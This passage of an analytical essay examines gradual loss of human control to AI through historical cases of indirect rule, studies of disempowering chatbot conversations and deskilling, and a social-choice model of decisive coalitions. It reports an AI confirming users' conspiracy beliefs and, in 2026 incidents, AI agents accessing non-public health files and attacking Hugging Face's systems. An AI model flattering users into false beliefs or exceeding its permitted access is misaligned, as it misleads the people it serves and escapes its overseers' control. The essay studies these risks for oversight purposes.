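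There is a serious argument for making some handovers irrevocable. Two hostile states might want an AI to settle their disputes, but if either could dismiss it after an unwelcome ruling, neither would be much safer. They could instead require both governments to agree to a dismissal and wait a year before it took effect. This would protect each state from a rash dismissal by the other while still allowing them to remove the AI.

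Consent is also a weaker justification for a permanent handover than it first appears. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. If a whole society handed over control, the majority would also be giving away the minority's freedom. And people's wish to hand over control would count for less if AI systems had helped to produce it. Chin and colleagues report that ideas in favour of AI succeeding humanity have gained momentum in recent years, and they mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI godhead. They recommend that humanity change its goals slowly enough to see whether the new ones help people.

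Later generations could not consent at all. Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should lapse after that long. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that a society whose laws kept expiring would be dangerously unstable.

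Madison was surely right that generations bind their successors all the time, often for the better. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which takes one option away from future Germans but protects their ability to choose among nearly all the others. A permanent handover to AI would instead settle one question by taking away people's means of settling any later one. Wrongly handing over control for good would also be harder to correct than wrongly waiting, because the next generation could still choose to hand over control but could not take it back. This favours waiting unless delay would be extremely harmful, for example if permanent AI rule were the only way to prevent an imminent nuclear war.

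Someone who hopes AIs will be worthy descendants of humanity could object that parents already hand over the world permanently to children they will not be able to control and whose values they may come to dislike. Hardly anyone thinks parents should keep a veto after they die. If AI successors were conscious, wise and kind, treating them differently may seem mere prejudice.

But human children inherit the ability to correct course, and the dead no longer need it. After a handover to AI, living people and their children would still be there but have no say over what happened to them. If the AI systems were conscious, people could share power with them, as older citizens do with younger ones, without giving up their own. Nobody yet knows how to establish whether an AI is conscious. If people handed over all their power because they believed the AI systems were conscious, and later found that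 they were wrong, they would need some way to take it back.

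## What indirect rule shows about authority that outlives control

People have given up power before and tried to take it back, although they gave it to other people. From the 1760s onwards, many Indian princes surrendered their armies and foreign policy to the British East India Company, a trading company that had begun to conquer territory. The princes kept their thrones, courts and titles. Historians call this indirect rule, in which an empire governs through local rulers and leaves them in office, but controls the decisions that matter most to it.

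Historians know how these cases of indirect rule ended, so they can ask whether the forms of authority survived the loss of control, when control was lost, and whether anyone regained it. Kulveit and colleagues use other historical comparisons, including oil states and the English aristocracy. The comparison with indirect rule is not theirs, so its weaknesses do not count against their argument.

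### Protection in exchange for a garrison

Many princes lost control through a subsidiary alliance. The Company promised to defend a prince against his enemies. In return, he paid for a Company garrison in his country, accepted a British official called a Resident at his court, and stopped employing other Europeans. He could no longer keep an independent army or deal with other states except through the Company. Formally, he still governed his own subjects.

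These terms reinforced one another. A prince who paid for the garrison had less to spend on his own soldiers, and with fewer soldiers he needed the garrison more. Without a foreign policy, he could not look for another protector. If he fell behind with his payments, the Company could demand land instead, which reduced his revenue.

*Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (Fisher, 1984) describes how a single Resident could control a state by giving its ruler "advice". British officials later copied the method in Malaya and in East and West Africa because it let them extend the empire without the cost and political trouble of annexation. But the Company found the system hard to operate and to justify, according to *Empire of Influence*, the Asian Review of Books' review of Callie Wilkinson's history of the Residencies. Residents also relied on Indian secretaries, clerks and messengers. *The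 Resident in Court Ritual, 1764–1858* (Fisher, 1990) draws on records of 523 of them.

Indirect rule could also deprive a prince's subjects of their last resort against him while he still had a good deal of power. Sir Thomas Munro, a Company officer, warned in 1817 that bad rulers in India had usually faced a palace coup, a rebellion or an invasion, and that British troops now protected them from all three. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar loss from AI that would let governments manage without their people's support.

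### Awadh from 1764 to 1856

Awadh, which the British called Oudh or Oude, was a rich state on the Ganges plain. Its rulers, the nawabs, were officially ministers of the Mughal emperor. In 1764 the Company defeated the emperor and the nawab, Shuja-ud-Daula, at the battle of Buxar, but the peace terms were mild. In the treaty of 1765, reproduced in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, each side promised to help the other if attacked. The nawab paid 5 million rupees towards the cost of the war, and English troops were to leave his territory, except for any garrisons at Chunar and Allahabad.

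The Company's commander-in-chief still feared that Shuja-ud-Daula would try to avenge his defeat. According to *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801* (Basu, 1943), the nawab agreed in 1768 to limit his army to 35,000 men and to train only some of them in the English manner. In 1774 he asked for the Company's help in a war against his neighbours, the Rohillas. The Company stationed two brigades in Awadh in 1775 and 1777, during the reign of his son Asaf-ud-Daula, who paid for them.

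Basu explains how this ruined Awadh's own army. The brigades became the country's main defence, so the nawab had little use for his own troops. His government scattered them among the tax collectors, who kept fewer soldiers than their allowances covered and pocketed the difference. Nobody inspected the troops, and Basu thinks that perhaps nobody understood how far the army had decayed until the nawab needed it in 1794.

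After a revolution in Rampur, a small territory that a Rohilla family held under the nawab, the nawab and his ministers wanted to annex it and take its treasure. Sir John Shore, the Company's Governor-General, wanted to leave it with another member of the family, and after some hesitation the nawab agreed. Shore wrote the proclamations explaining the nawab's declaration of war, and the Company's army won the battle. Although the nawab had issued the orders in his own name, Shore decided the settlement, which gave the nawab the treasure but not the territory.

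The annual subsidy for protection rose from £315,000 to £950,000 in 25 years, according to a charge that James Paull, a member of parliament, brought against the former Governor-General Richard Wellesley in 1806. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, prints the charge in full. In 1787 the Company promised not to interfere in the nawab's government. Ten years later, Shore dismissed Asaf-ud-Daula's favourite minister. When Asaf-ud-Daula died that autumn, the Company first accepted his heir, then deposed him and put Saadat Ali on the throne. Saadat Ali had to pay 1.2 million rupees towards the cost of enthroning him, but his treaty promised him full authority over his "hereditary dominions, his troops, and his subjects".

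Wellesley pressed him to disband those troops and sent in more Company troops, which Saadat Ali also had to pay for. In 1799 the nawab offered to abdicate in favour of his son, but refused when Wellesley proposed that the Company take over the whole state. By July 1801 Company officials were telling his tax collectors not to pay him. He complained that the officials had taken away his means of collecting revenue and then demanded payment.

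He gave in that November, in a treaty that The National Archives dates to the 10th. He ceded about half of Awadh, which yielded some 13.5 million rupees a year, to replace a subsidy of 7.6 million. Paull's account of Wellesley's motives needs caution, because Paull wanted Wellesley impeached and the Commons later rejected the case. But the main terms are not in doubt. Sleeman, who was a Resident in Awadh and thought better of the Company than Paull did, gives much the same figure for the ceded land in *A Journey Through the Kingdom of Oude, in 1849-1850*. The nawab kept only a small army and had to follow the advice of British officers. In exchange, the Company guaranteed his remaining territory and promised to ask for no more money to defend it.

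Awadh lasted another 55 years on these terms. Saadat Ali ran his half of the country carefully and left 140 million rupees in a treasury that, according to Sleeman, had been empty when he came to power. His successor became a king in 1819 with British encouragement. Later Governors-General warned several kings that they would lose their government if they did not improve it. The last king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign a treaty giving up his government, but the Company still annexed Awadh in 1856.

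### Several dates for one loss

It is hard to say when Awadh's rulers lost control, because they lost different powers at different times.

| Power | First serious loss | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1768: the nawab accepts a limit of 35,000 men | 1801: he accepts a much lower limit; 1837: the army has about 68,000 men |
| Diplomacy | By about 1779: treaties bar relations with foreign states | The rulers never regain it |
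| Revenue | 1781: the nawab promises to follow British advice on spending | 1801: he cedes about half his territory |
| Choice of ministers | 1797: the Governor-General dismisses a favourite minister | 1831: another Governor-General leaves the choice to the king |
| Succession | 1798: the Company deposes one nawab and enthrones another | 1837: the Company settles a disputed succession |
| Title | 1856: annexation ends the monarchy | None, but the title had risen in 1819 |

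Someone who judged by limits on the army would date the loss of control to 1768, while someone who judged by the title would date it to 1856. They might disagree about the date even if they agreed about every event.

Some of these markers also moved in the wrong direction. After 1801, Saadat Ali cut his army from 80,000 men to 30,000. By the late 1820s it had grown back to about 60,000, well over the limit. It was no better able to resist the Company, though its growth might have looked like a recovery. Sleeman explains that the Company had become reluctant to send troops to help collect taxes without first investigating whether the demand was just. The king's ministers disliked the scrutiny and raised more soldiers to avoid it. In 1831, 45,000 of them were in the countryside, forcing landholders to pay. Only about 20,000 of the soldiers in 1837 belonged to what the court called its regular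 army, and Sleeman describes even those as badly paid, armed and disciplined.

The choice of ministers is just as misleading. In 1831 the Governor-General, Lord William Bentinck, declined to help choose the king's minister. He told the king that the appointment was the king's own act, and that the king would be responsible for its results. If misrule continued, Bentinck would ask London for permission to take over the country. This gave the king a freer choice but also let the Company blame him for what followed. The official who signs AI-prepared benefit decisions could similarly bear sole responsibility for their results.

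The ministers' success in enlarging the army also shows that the kings kept some power. The kings ignored British advice about their internal government for decades, and Sleeman complains that fifty years of British efforts had failed to make them govern properly. The Company controlled Awadh's defence and foreign relations much more firmly than it controlled how a tax collector treated a village, so by 1801 Awadh's rulers had lost control of only some decisions.

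The best single date for the whole loss is 1801, because Saadat Ali held out for as long as he could and still lost half his country. Historians can learn much less from Asaf-ud-Daula's rule, because he remained the Company's faithful friend and rarely tested what it would let him refuse. He may already have lost as much control as Saadat Ali without knowing it.

The point of no return is harder to date than the losses. Basu thinks the able Shuja-ud-Daula might have rebuilt his military strength after Buxar in 1764. That would put the point of no return later, perhaps when the next nawab relied on the Company's brigades for protection and let his own army decay. But Basu also calls Awadh's fate inevitable, because its people had no share in its despotic government. Outcomes are easy to call inevitable in hindsight, and nobody knows what a reformed Awadh could have done, since no ruler reformed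 it in time.

### Why the ruler's rank rose

The Company gave up very little when the nawab, Ghazi-ud-Din Haidar, became a king in 1819. His new title ended his subordination, in theory, to the Mughal emperor, whose name still carried weight across northern India. This suited the Company because it weakened a possible rival. Ghazi-ud-Din Haidar had also lent the Company 10 million rupees for a war with Nepal. His treaty obligations stayed the same. A higher title is poor evidence that its holder has more control when the more powerful party grants it.

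The Company also tried to protect the dignity of a king it controlled. When the throne fell vacant in 1837, the Resident followed instructions from 1832 that he had kept secret and supported the late king's uncle against a boy whom the palace had once treated as the heir. He also had the uncle sign a declaration of absolute submission. The government in Calcutta approved of everything except the declaration, which it annulled because demanding such a promise from a sovereign already largely under its control would look undignified. The Governor-General sent a letter of congratulation instead.

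People in Lucknow, the capital, took this recognition seriously. Rumours spread that the Governor-General wanted 20 million rupees for it and that the public would have to pay. The king told the Resident that the announcement would greatly strengthen his position. The ceremony affected whom officials and subjects obeyed, even though it did not make the king independent. Fisher argues that formal meetings between rulers and Residents also helped to change the political relationship they reflected. Residents gradually gained more influence over the rituals. Around Delhi, the Company went further and governed in the Mughal emperor's name without involving him.

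The forms of authority survived in Awadh because they were useful to both sides. The king kept his income, his dynasty and protection from rebels. The Company got a buffer state, and others did most of the work of governing it. The arrangement ended when the Company decided that direct rule would serve it better.

The treaty of 1837 had offered the king some protection against this. If misrule endangered public order, British officers could take over the affected districts, but the handover was revocable. They had to pay the surplus revenue to the king and keep local institutions going where possible, so that they could later return the districts to him. The Company's directors in London objected to the treaty, but in 1839 the king was told only that he no longer had to pay for a military force the treaty had created. The Governor-General still cited the treaty as binding in 1847, but the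 Company treated it as void when it annexed Awadh. According to Hansard, one speaker in the House of Lords argued in 1856 that the directors had disallowed only the military clause. The king had no court to appeal to, so the stronger party decided which treaty was in force.

### Egypt and its creditors

Egypt lost control through debt, and its formal status changed last. In law it was an Ottoman province with a hereditary governor. Ismail, who ruled from 1863, persuaded the sultan to give him the grander title of khedive in 1867 and, by 1873, wide powers to borrow money and enlarge his army, which made him more independent on paper than he had ever been. In 1876 he could not pay his European creditors, and commissioners representing them took charge of the revenues that secured the debt. British and French controllers began to supervise the budget later that year.

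Two years later a Briton became Egypt's finance minister and a Frenchman its minister of public works. Ismail dismissed them in 1879, and the European powers persuaded the sultan to depose him. When Egyptian army officers led a movement against foreign influence, Britain invaded in 1882 and stayed. Its representative, Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, was officially only a consul-general, like other countries' diplomats. But in 1884 the British government told him that Egyptian ministers who would not follow its advice on important questions must resign. Much of this way of governing came from India. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* cites research by Roger Owen showing that at least seven of the leading figures in Britain's Egyptian administration had significant experience in India.

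Britain declared a protectorate only in December 1914, after going to war with the Ottoman Empire. It deposed the khedive and gave his successor the title of sultan. As in Awadh, the ruler's rank rose when he had little control left. Someone who relied on Egypt's legal status would therefore date the loss of control 38 years later than someone who relied on its finances. Ismail's dismissal of the ministers in 1879 is a better date than either, because it was an act of refusal and he lost his throne for it.

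Foreign control in Egypt, unlike in Awadh, began without a military defeat, which makes the case relevant to gradual disempowerment. Ismail borrowed for railways, canals and a modern army, as well as for his palaces, and many of the loans must have seemed sensible at the time. Together they gave his creditors a claim on most of what his government did. It took an invasion to keep foreign control in place once Egyptians resisted it.

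### Japan and its unequal treaties

Japan also signed away some of its powers, but it recovered them. In 1858 it agreed to treaties that put the citizens of five Western countries in Japan under their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. Japan also lost the right to set tariffs, and an agreement in 1866 held most of them at about 5%. These losses were serious, but Japan kept its armed forces, taxes and diplomacy, and it still chose its own rulers.

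Japan could begin to reform itself because it could remove a government that had failed. In 1868, a coalition of regional lords and samurai overthrew the shogun, the military ruler who had signed the treaties with the foreign powers, and those powers declared themselves neutral. In Awadh, the East India Company had promised to defend the ruler against domestic as well as foreign enemies, so a similar revolution would have had to defeat the British garrison.

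The new government created a national tax system, a conscript army and legal codes on European lines. It took out two foreign loans in the early 1870s and then avoided them for over twenty years, so it never gave creditors the hold they had on Egypt. Its first attempts to revise the treaties failed. A plan to put foreign judges in Japanese courts caused such an outcry in 1887 that the foreign minister resigned. Two years later, a nationalist threw a bomb at his successor, who lost a leg, and the government dropped another compromise. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts starting in 1899, and other countries followed. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, more than half a century after the first treaties.

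Japan noticed a bad arrangement, agreed to change it, failed, and tried again until it succeeded. Its institutions helped, but so did its distance from Europe, the absence of a single dominant empire, and Britain's desire by the 1890s for a friend in the region against Russia. An equally well-organised state next to British Bengal might have done worse. Japan also kept most of its capacity throughout, so its example is weak evidence about whether a country can rebuild that capacity after losing it.

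Japan then used indirect rule in Korea. Korea's king had taken the title of emperor in 1897. In 1905 Japan made Korea a protectorate under a Japanese Resident-General, and annexed it five years later.

### What returned when the empire left

Awadh never regained its independence. In 1857 a mutiny in the Company's army became a wide revolt, and rebels in Lucknow crowned Wajid Ali Shah's young son. The British retook the city the next year. The rebels' choice suggests that people who want to resist can still rally around an office after its holder has lost control. Rebels in Japan did this more successfully in 1868, when they claimed to be restoring the emperor to power after centuries in which emperors had mostly reigned without ruling.

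Egypt regained formal independence before it regained control. In 1919 strikes and protests made British rule much harder to maintain, and Britain declared Egypt independent in 1922. The sultan became a king, but Britain kept control of defence, imperial communications and the protection of foreigners. In 1942 British tanks surrounded the royal palace until the king appointed the prime minister Britain wanted. The last British troops under the old arrangements left in 1956, eighty years after the debt commissioners arrived.

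After the revolt of 1857, Britain stopped annexing India's princely states and promised to respect its treaties with their rulers. When Britain left India in 1947, those treaties lapsed, and the princes regained full sovereignty in British law. They had more formal independence than their families had enjoyed for a century or more, but most had no army that could defend it and no experience of foreign policy. Within about two years, nearly all of their states had joined India or Pakistan. The Nizam of Hyderabad, whose predecessor had accepted a subsidiary alliance in 1798, tried to stay independent until the Indian army defeated his forces in a few days in 1948.

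On this evidence, restoring someone's right to decide does not restore their ability to use it. But the princes' subjects had never controlled these states, and in India they gained the vote. A ruler's permanent loss can be a gain for the people he ruled, so the fate of a dynasty is a poor proxy for a society's capacity to correct course.

### Where the comparison fails

The Company's officials had aims and wrote them down. According to Paull's charge, Wellesley told his Resident that the "grand object" was exclusive civil and military authority over Awadh. Gradual disempowerment may happen without anyone holding such an aim. That could make matters worse, because an empire's rulers can change their minds or decide to leave, whereas an automated economy might have nobody in charge who could make that decision. Matters could also be better than they were in Awadh, because the Company's interests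 were opposed to the nawab's from the start, while people would design AI systems and might succeed in designing them without interests opposed to those of humans.

Force was also present almost throughout. The Company won at Buxar before it signed its first treaty with Awadh, and its troops were moving towards Saadat Ali's capital when it demanded his land. These cases show that the forms of authority can outlive control for decades after a conquest or under the threat of one, but not that a society could lose control without coercion. Egypt before 1879 comes closest to showing that, though its creditors had the backing of powerful governments.

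Many of the rulers also understood what was happening to them. In 1799 Saadat Ali protested that the changes to his army would leave him no authority over his dominions or his subjects, and Paull thought Saadat Ali had hoped to appeal in person to the king and parliament in England. His case suggests that noticing a loss of power may not be enough to prevent it. It is not evidence that a whole society could fail to notice one, because the people who lost power in Awadh could see exactly who was taking it.

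Where countries regained control, events elsewhere helped a great deal. Two world wars weakened Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had little wish to preserve the British empire, and Japan could take advantage of rivalries between Western powers. A global loss of control to AI would rule out such outside help. A loss confined to a few countries would be much more like the imperial cases and much easier to reverse.

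The British Empire also never stopped needing the people it ruled. Awadh was one of the main recruiting grounds for the Company's army, which is partly why the mutiny of 1857 was so dangerous. Residents could not work without Indian secretaries, and the British could not run Egypt's railways without Egyptian workers, who joined the strikes of 1919. Colonial subjects could make the empire expensive to run by withholding their labour, which eventually helped persuade Britain to leave, but people whose work AI had replaced could not do the same.

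## Whether people would notice the loss

Saadat Ali knew what he was losing because the East India Company demanded it openly. In a gradual loss of control to AI, nobody might ever make such an open demand. People would have to infer the loss from many changes that each looked harmless or even welcome, and do so while they still had leverage. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency. He thinks the loss could even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier.

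### Why the loss could be hard to see

People tend to judge their society partly by how they are doing themselves, and they might be doing well. Suppose an economy grows fivefold while households' share of all spending falls from 70% to 20%. If the population stays the same, the average household spends 43% more than before. Most families would probably say that life had improved, although their share of the spending that steers production had fallen by more than two-thirds. A statistics office could publish both figures, but people would feel only the rise in their own spending in their daily lives.

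Anyone who suspected a problem might have to ask an AI about it. If AI systems compiled the statistics, summarised the complaints and answered journalists' questions, people would judge AI's influence by evidence that AI had selected. This could mislead them even if no system ever lied. A ministry's AI might sort a million letters into forty categories that its designers chose years earlier, and a new kind of grievance would end up under "other". Boudreaux adds that if AI also chose which options officials saw, they would not know about the ones it had left out. A minister could partly protect herself by reading a few hundred randomly chosen letters a month.

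People might not see the need to correct course. Sahoo describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which people trust AI most where they are least able to check it. A system's decision based on a stated objective can look more impartial than an official's personal judgement, especially if the subject is too complicated for anyone to verify the result.

People may also come to want less. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw their condition as something to complain about. Citizens who had lost their say could similarly tell pollsters they were content with how much they had. A more informative test would be to let some of them try the alternative, for example by giving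 a town real control of its budget for five years and then asking residents whether they wanted to give it up.

People also might not find out that a power they never used had stopped working. Awadh's army decayed for years before the nawab needed it. Real weapons in luggage are so rare that an airport screener could stop looking properly without anyone noticing, so many airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. A ministry could similarly plant flawed recommendations among those its officials are asked to approve. Testing whether a parliament could still switch off an AI that ran the country's payments would be much harder, because a realistic test might cause some of the damage people feared.

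Some safeguards could make the loss harder to see. Sahoo argues that registers for challenging AI decisions may speed up disempowerment through "legitimacy laundering". In Sahoo's scenario, people accept the system as fair because the register has recorded their objections and auditors have apparently reviewed them. Institutions then use this acceptance to delegate more to AI. People don't notice that the auditors are also AI systems and that hardly any objections succeed.

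Sahoo asserts this mechanism but doesn't include it in the paper's equations, and the paper's simulation suggests the opposite, since registers and similar safeguards delay the reversibility threshold by about seven years. But the psychology has some independent support. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students thought a work target was fairer if they had been able to comment on it, even if only after it was final. The effect was larger when their comments could still change the target.

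A low success rate for objections would not prove that a register was empty, because good decisions also attract few valid objections. To check, independent people would have to decide a random sample of the rejected cases from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer.

### Whether the decline began before AI

In Sahoo's account, governments first delegate to AI and then become less able to judge what it does. But people may already have become worse at recognising problems and acting on them, in which case they would delegate faster and notice less from the start.

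Some evidence suggests that skills were declining before AI was widely used. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults with the weakest reading skills rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, when chatbots had only just become popular. Thomas Kane, an education researcher at Harvard, traces a fall in American pupils' progress to the years before the pandemic, after policymakers weakened the testing rules that had shown which schools were failing. If he is right, the United States weakened one of its ways of noticing decline, and AI played no part in it.

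These trends are weak evidence about a whole society's ability to notice problems. Japan corrected its course after 1868 although many of its people could not read. Widespread literacy mattered less than having some people who understood the problem and could get enough others to follow them.

The order affects how much warning people would get. When capacity falls by 17% a year, as it can in Sahoo's equation, a government that started with 30% less capacity would reach any given threshold only about two years sooner. But the paper also assumes that weaker institutions delegate more. In its model, institutions that start out strong can limit their delegation, while those that start out weak end up delegating everything, so an earlier decline could determine which outcome occurs.

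An earlier decline in people's judgment would make it harder to blame AI for a later one. Someone who found that people had become worse at weighing evidence since 2023 would need to know how quickly they had been getting worse before then.

### Users who liked being misled

Researchers have better evidence on whether individuals notice what AI does to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study is narrower. It counts people as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

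Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

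Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe potential to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for severe potential to distort actions, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. The risk was concentrated in personal matters, with moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

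Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and they mostly accepted the answer. Claude was not usually pushing them towards anything. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

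Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values, often because they regretted it. Some who had sent messages written by Claude said that it "wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, because they had not recognised a mistake to complain about.

AI companies can use ratings like these to train later models, which might then mislead people more often in ways those people like. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts which answers people prefer, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing answers by its scores did not change the share of disempowering ones much. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means the training signal did little to discourage such answers.

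Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone who changed slowly over a year.

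### Doctors and developers

Professionals can also misjudge what AI does to their work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

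Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the results surprised him and suspected that doctors had come to rely on the AI too much. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel, so her own experience would give her little reason to think she was getting worse.

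Differences between the patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the decline, because the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning patients to them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A larger trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference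 between their first and last rates was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. Sharma and colleagues would not always count even a permanent loss as disempowerment, since people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost little if they have satellite navigation. Losing the skills needed to check the AI would be more serious.

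Programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial by the research organisation METR in which sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

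That result is out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. In METR's follow-up, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial may have excluded the work where AI helped most.

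Measuring AI's effects became harder as people grew attached to it. It would also become harder in medicine if a hospital used AI in every colonoscopy, because there would be no unassisted procedures left for comparison. A society that wanted to know what it was losing might have to keep some work free of AI on purpose. Margaret Mitchell makes a related proposal in CBS News, which she calls "strategic friction". Companies would keep people involved at set points in automated work so that they pay attention to important problems they might otherwise overlook.

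### Why these studies don't measure a society

A society can notice things that most of its members miss. The Polish doctors and METR's developers did not have to detect the effects themselves, because researchers measured and published them. Very few people measured ozone, but governments believed those who did. If a society keeps independent researchers and listens to them, it could correct course even though most people judge their own situation badly.

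A group can also become worse at judging while each of its members gets better. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority will almost certainly be right. If they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time, each voter will do much better, but the majority will be wrong one time in ten. Researchers who studied only individual voters would find only the improvement.

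None of the studies tested whether people could recognise a shared problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but their findings suggest that user satisfaction would be a poor warning sign of that loss.

### How quickly people noticed the incidents of 2026

An incident in 2026 shows how long an organisation took to notice and respond when its AI agent accessed files it should not have. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of the access and 84 days after it happened.

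The response was much faster after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. On 18 August, 36 days after the attack ended, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training.

The Hugging Face case is evidence that people can still correct course. The victim noticed the attack, both companies took it seriously, and OpenAI changed what it was doing within weeks. The disclosure also helped prompt AI employees' July letter about slowing down automated research.

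But Hugging Face owned the systems that the agents had attacked, so it had good reason to investigate and complain. Nobody had to argue about whether a break-in was bad. The attack also had a date, and investigators could work backwards from it to the agents responsible. The Medicare case shows that a response can take months even with an identifiable victim. A slow loss of public influence would have no single victim or date, and many of the people affected might be pleased with each step.

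People have noticed slow, invisible damage before, including the loss of ozone. But scientists knew what to measure to detect ozone loss, whereas researchers do not yet agree on a comparable measure of people's influence over their society.

The incidents could make slow drift either easier or harder to notice. Sahoo expects vivid crises to draw attention away from slow problems, and a government that had dealt competently with several break-ins might conclude that it had AI under control. The employees' letter is an example of the opposite, since a vivid incident led people to worry publicly about a slower change. But one letter is weak evidence, and people who work on AI every day may be quicker than the public to make that connection.

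If officials gradually stopped overruling their AI systems over fifteen years, there might never be an incident for anyone to disclose. A journalist who suspected this was happening could ask how many recommendations officials had rejected each year and how long they had spent on each decision. She would get a useful answer only if someone had started keeping those records before the change began.

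## How the threshold could be measured

Records of how often officials overrule their AI systems would show a trend, but not how much further it could go before people were unable to reverse it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, to work out whose agreement is enough to settle a choice and how that changes as AI systems take part.

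### Counting decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a group's choice. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive but not minimal, because the remaining three could still decide if one left. The committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way of picking three members out of five.

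Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes who shares the power to decide, the size of the minimal coalitions is the number of participants who must agree, and their composition is the mix of people and AI systems. The same metrics could apply to a company board or a ministry, and repeated measurements could show whether a change was speeding up.

Suppose AI systems take over the committee's seats one at a time. In the last column of the table, each person independently has a 70% chance of supporting a reform, and every AI member opposes it.

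| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 34% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The first AI system takes a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten coalitions that people could form without AI. With two AI seats, the three remaining people must all agree to overrule the AI members. With three, people hold 40% of the seats but can pass nothing on their own, while the AI members can pass anything.

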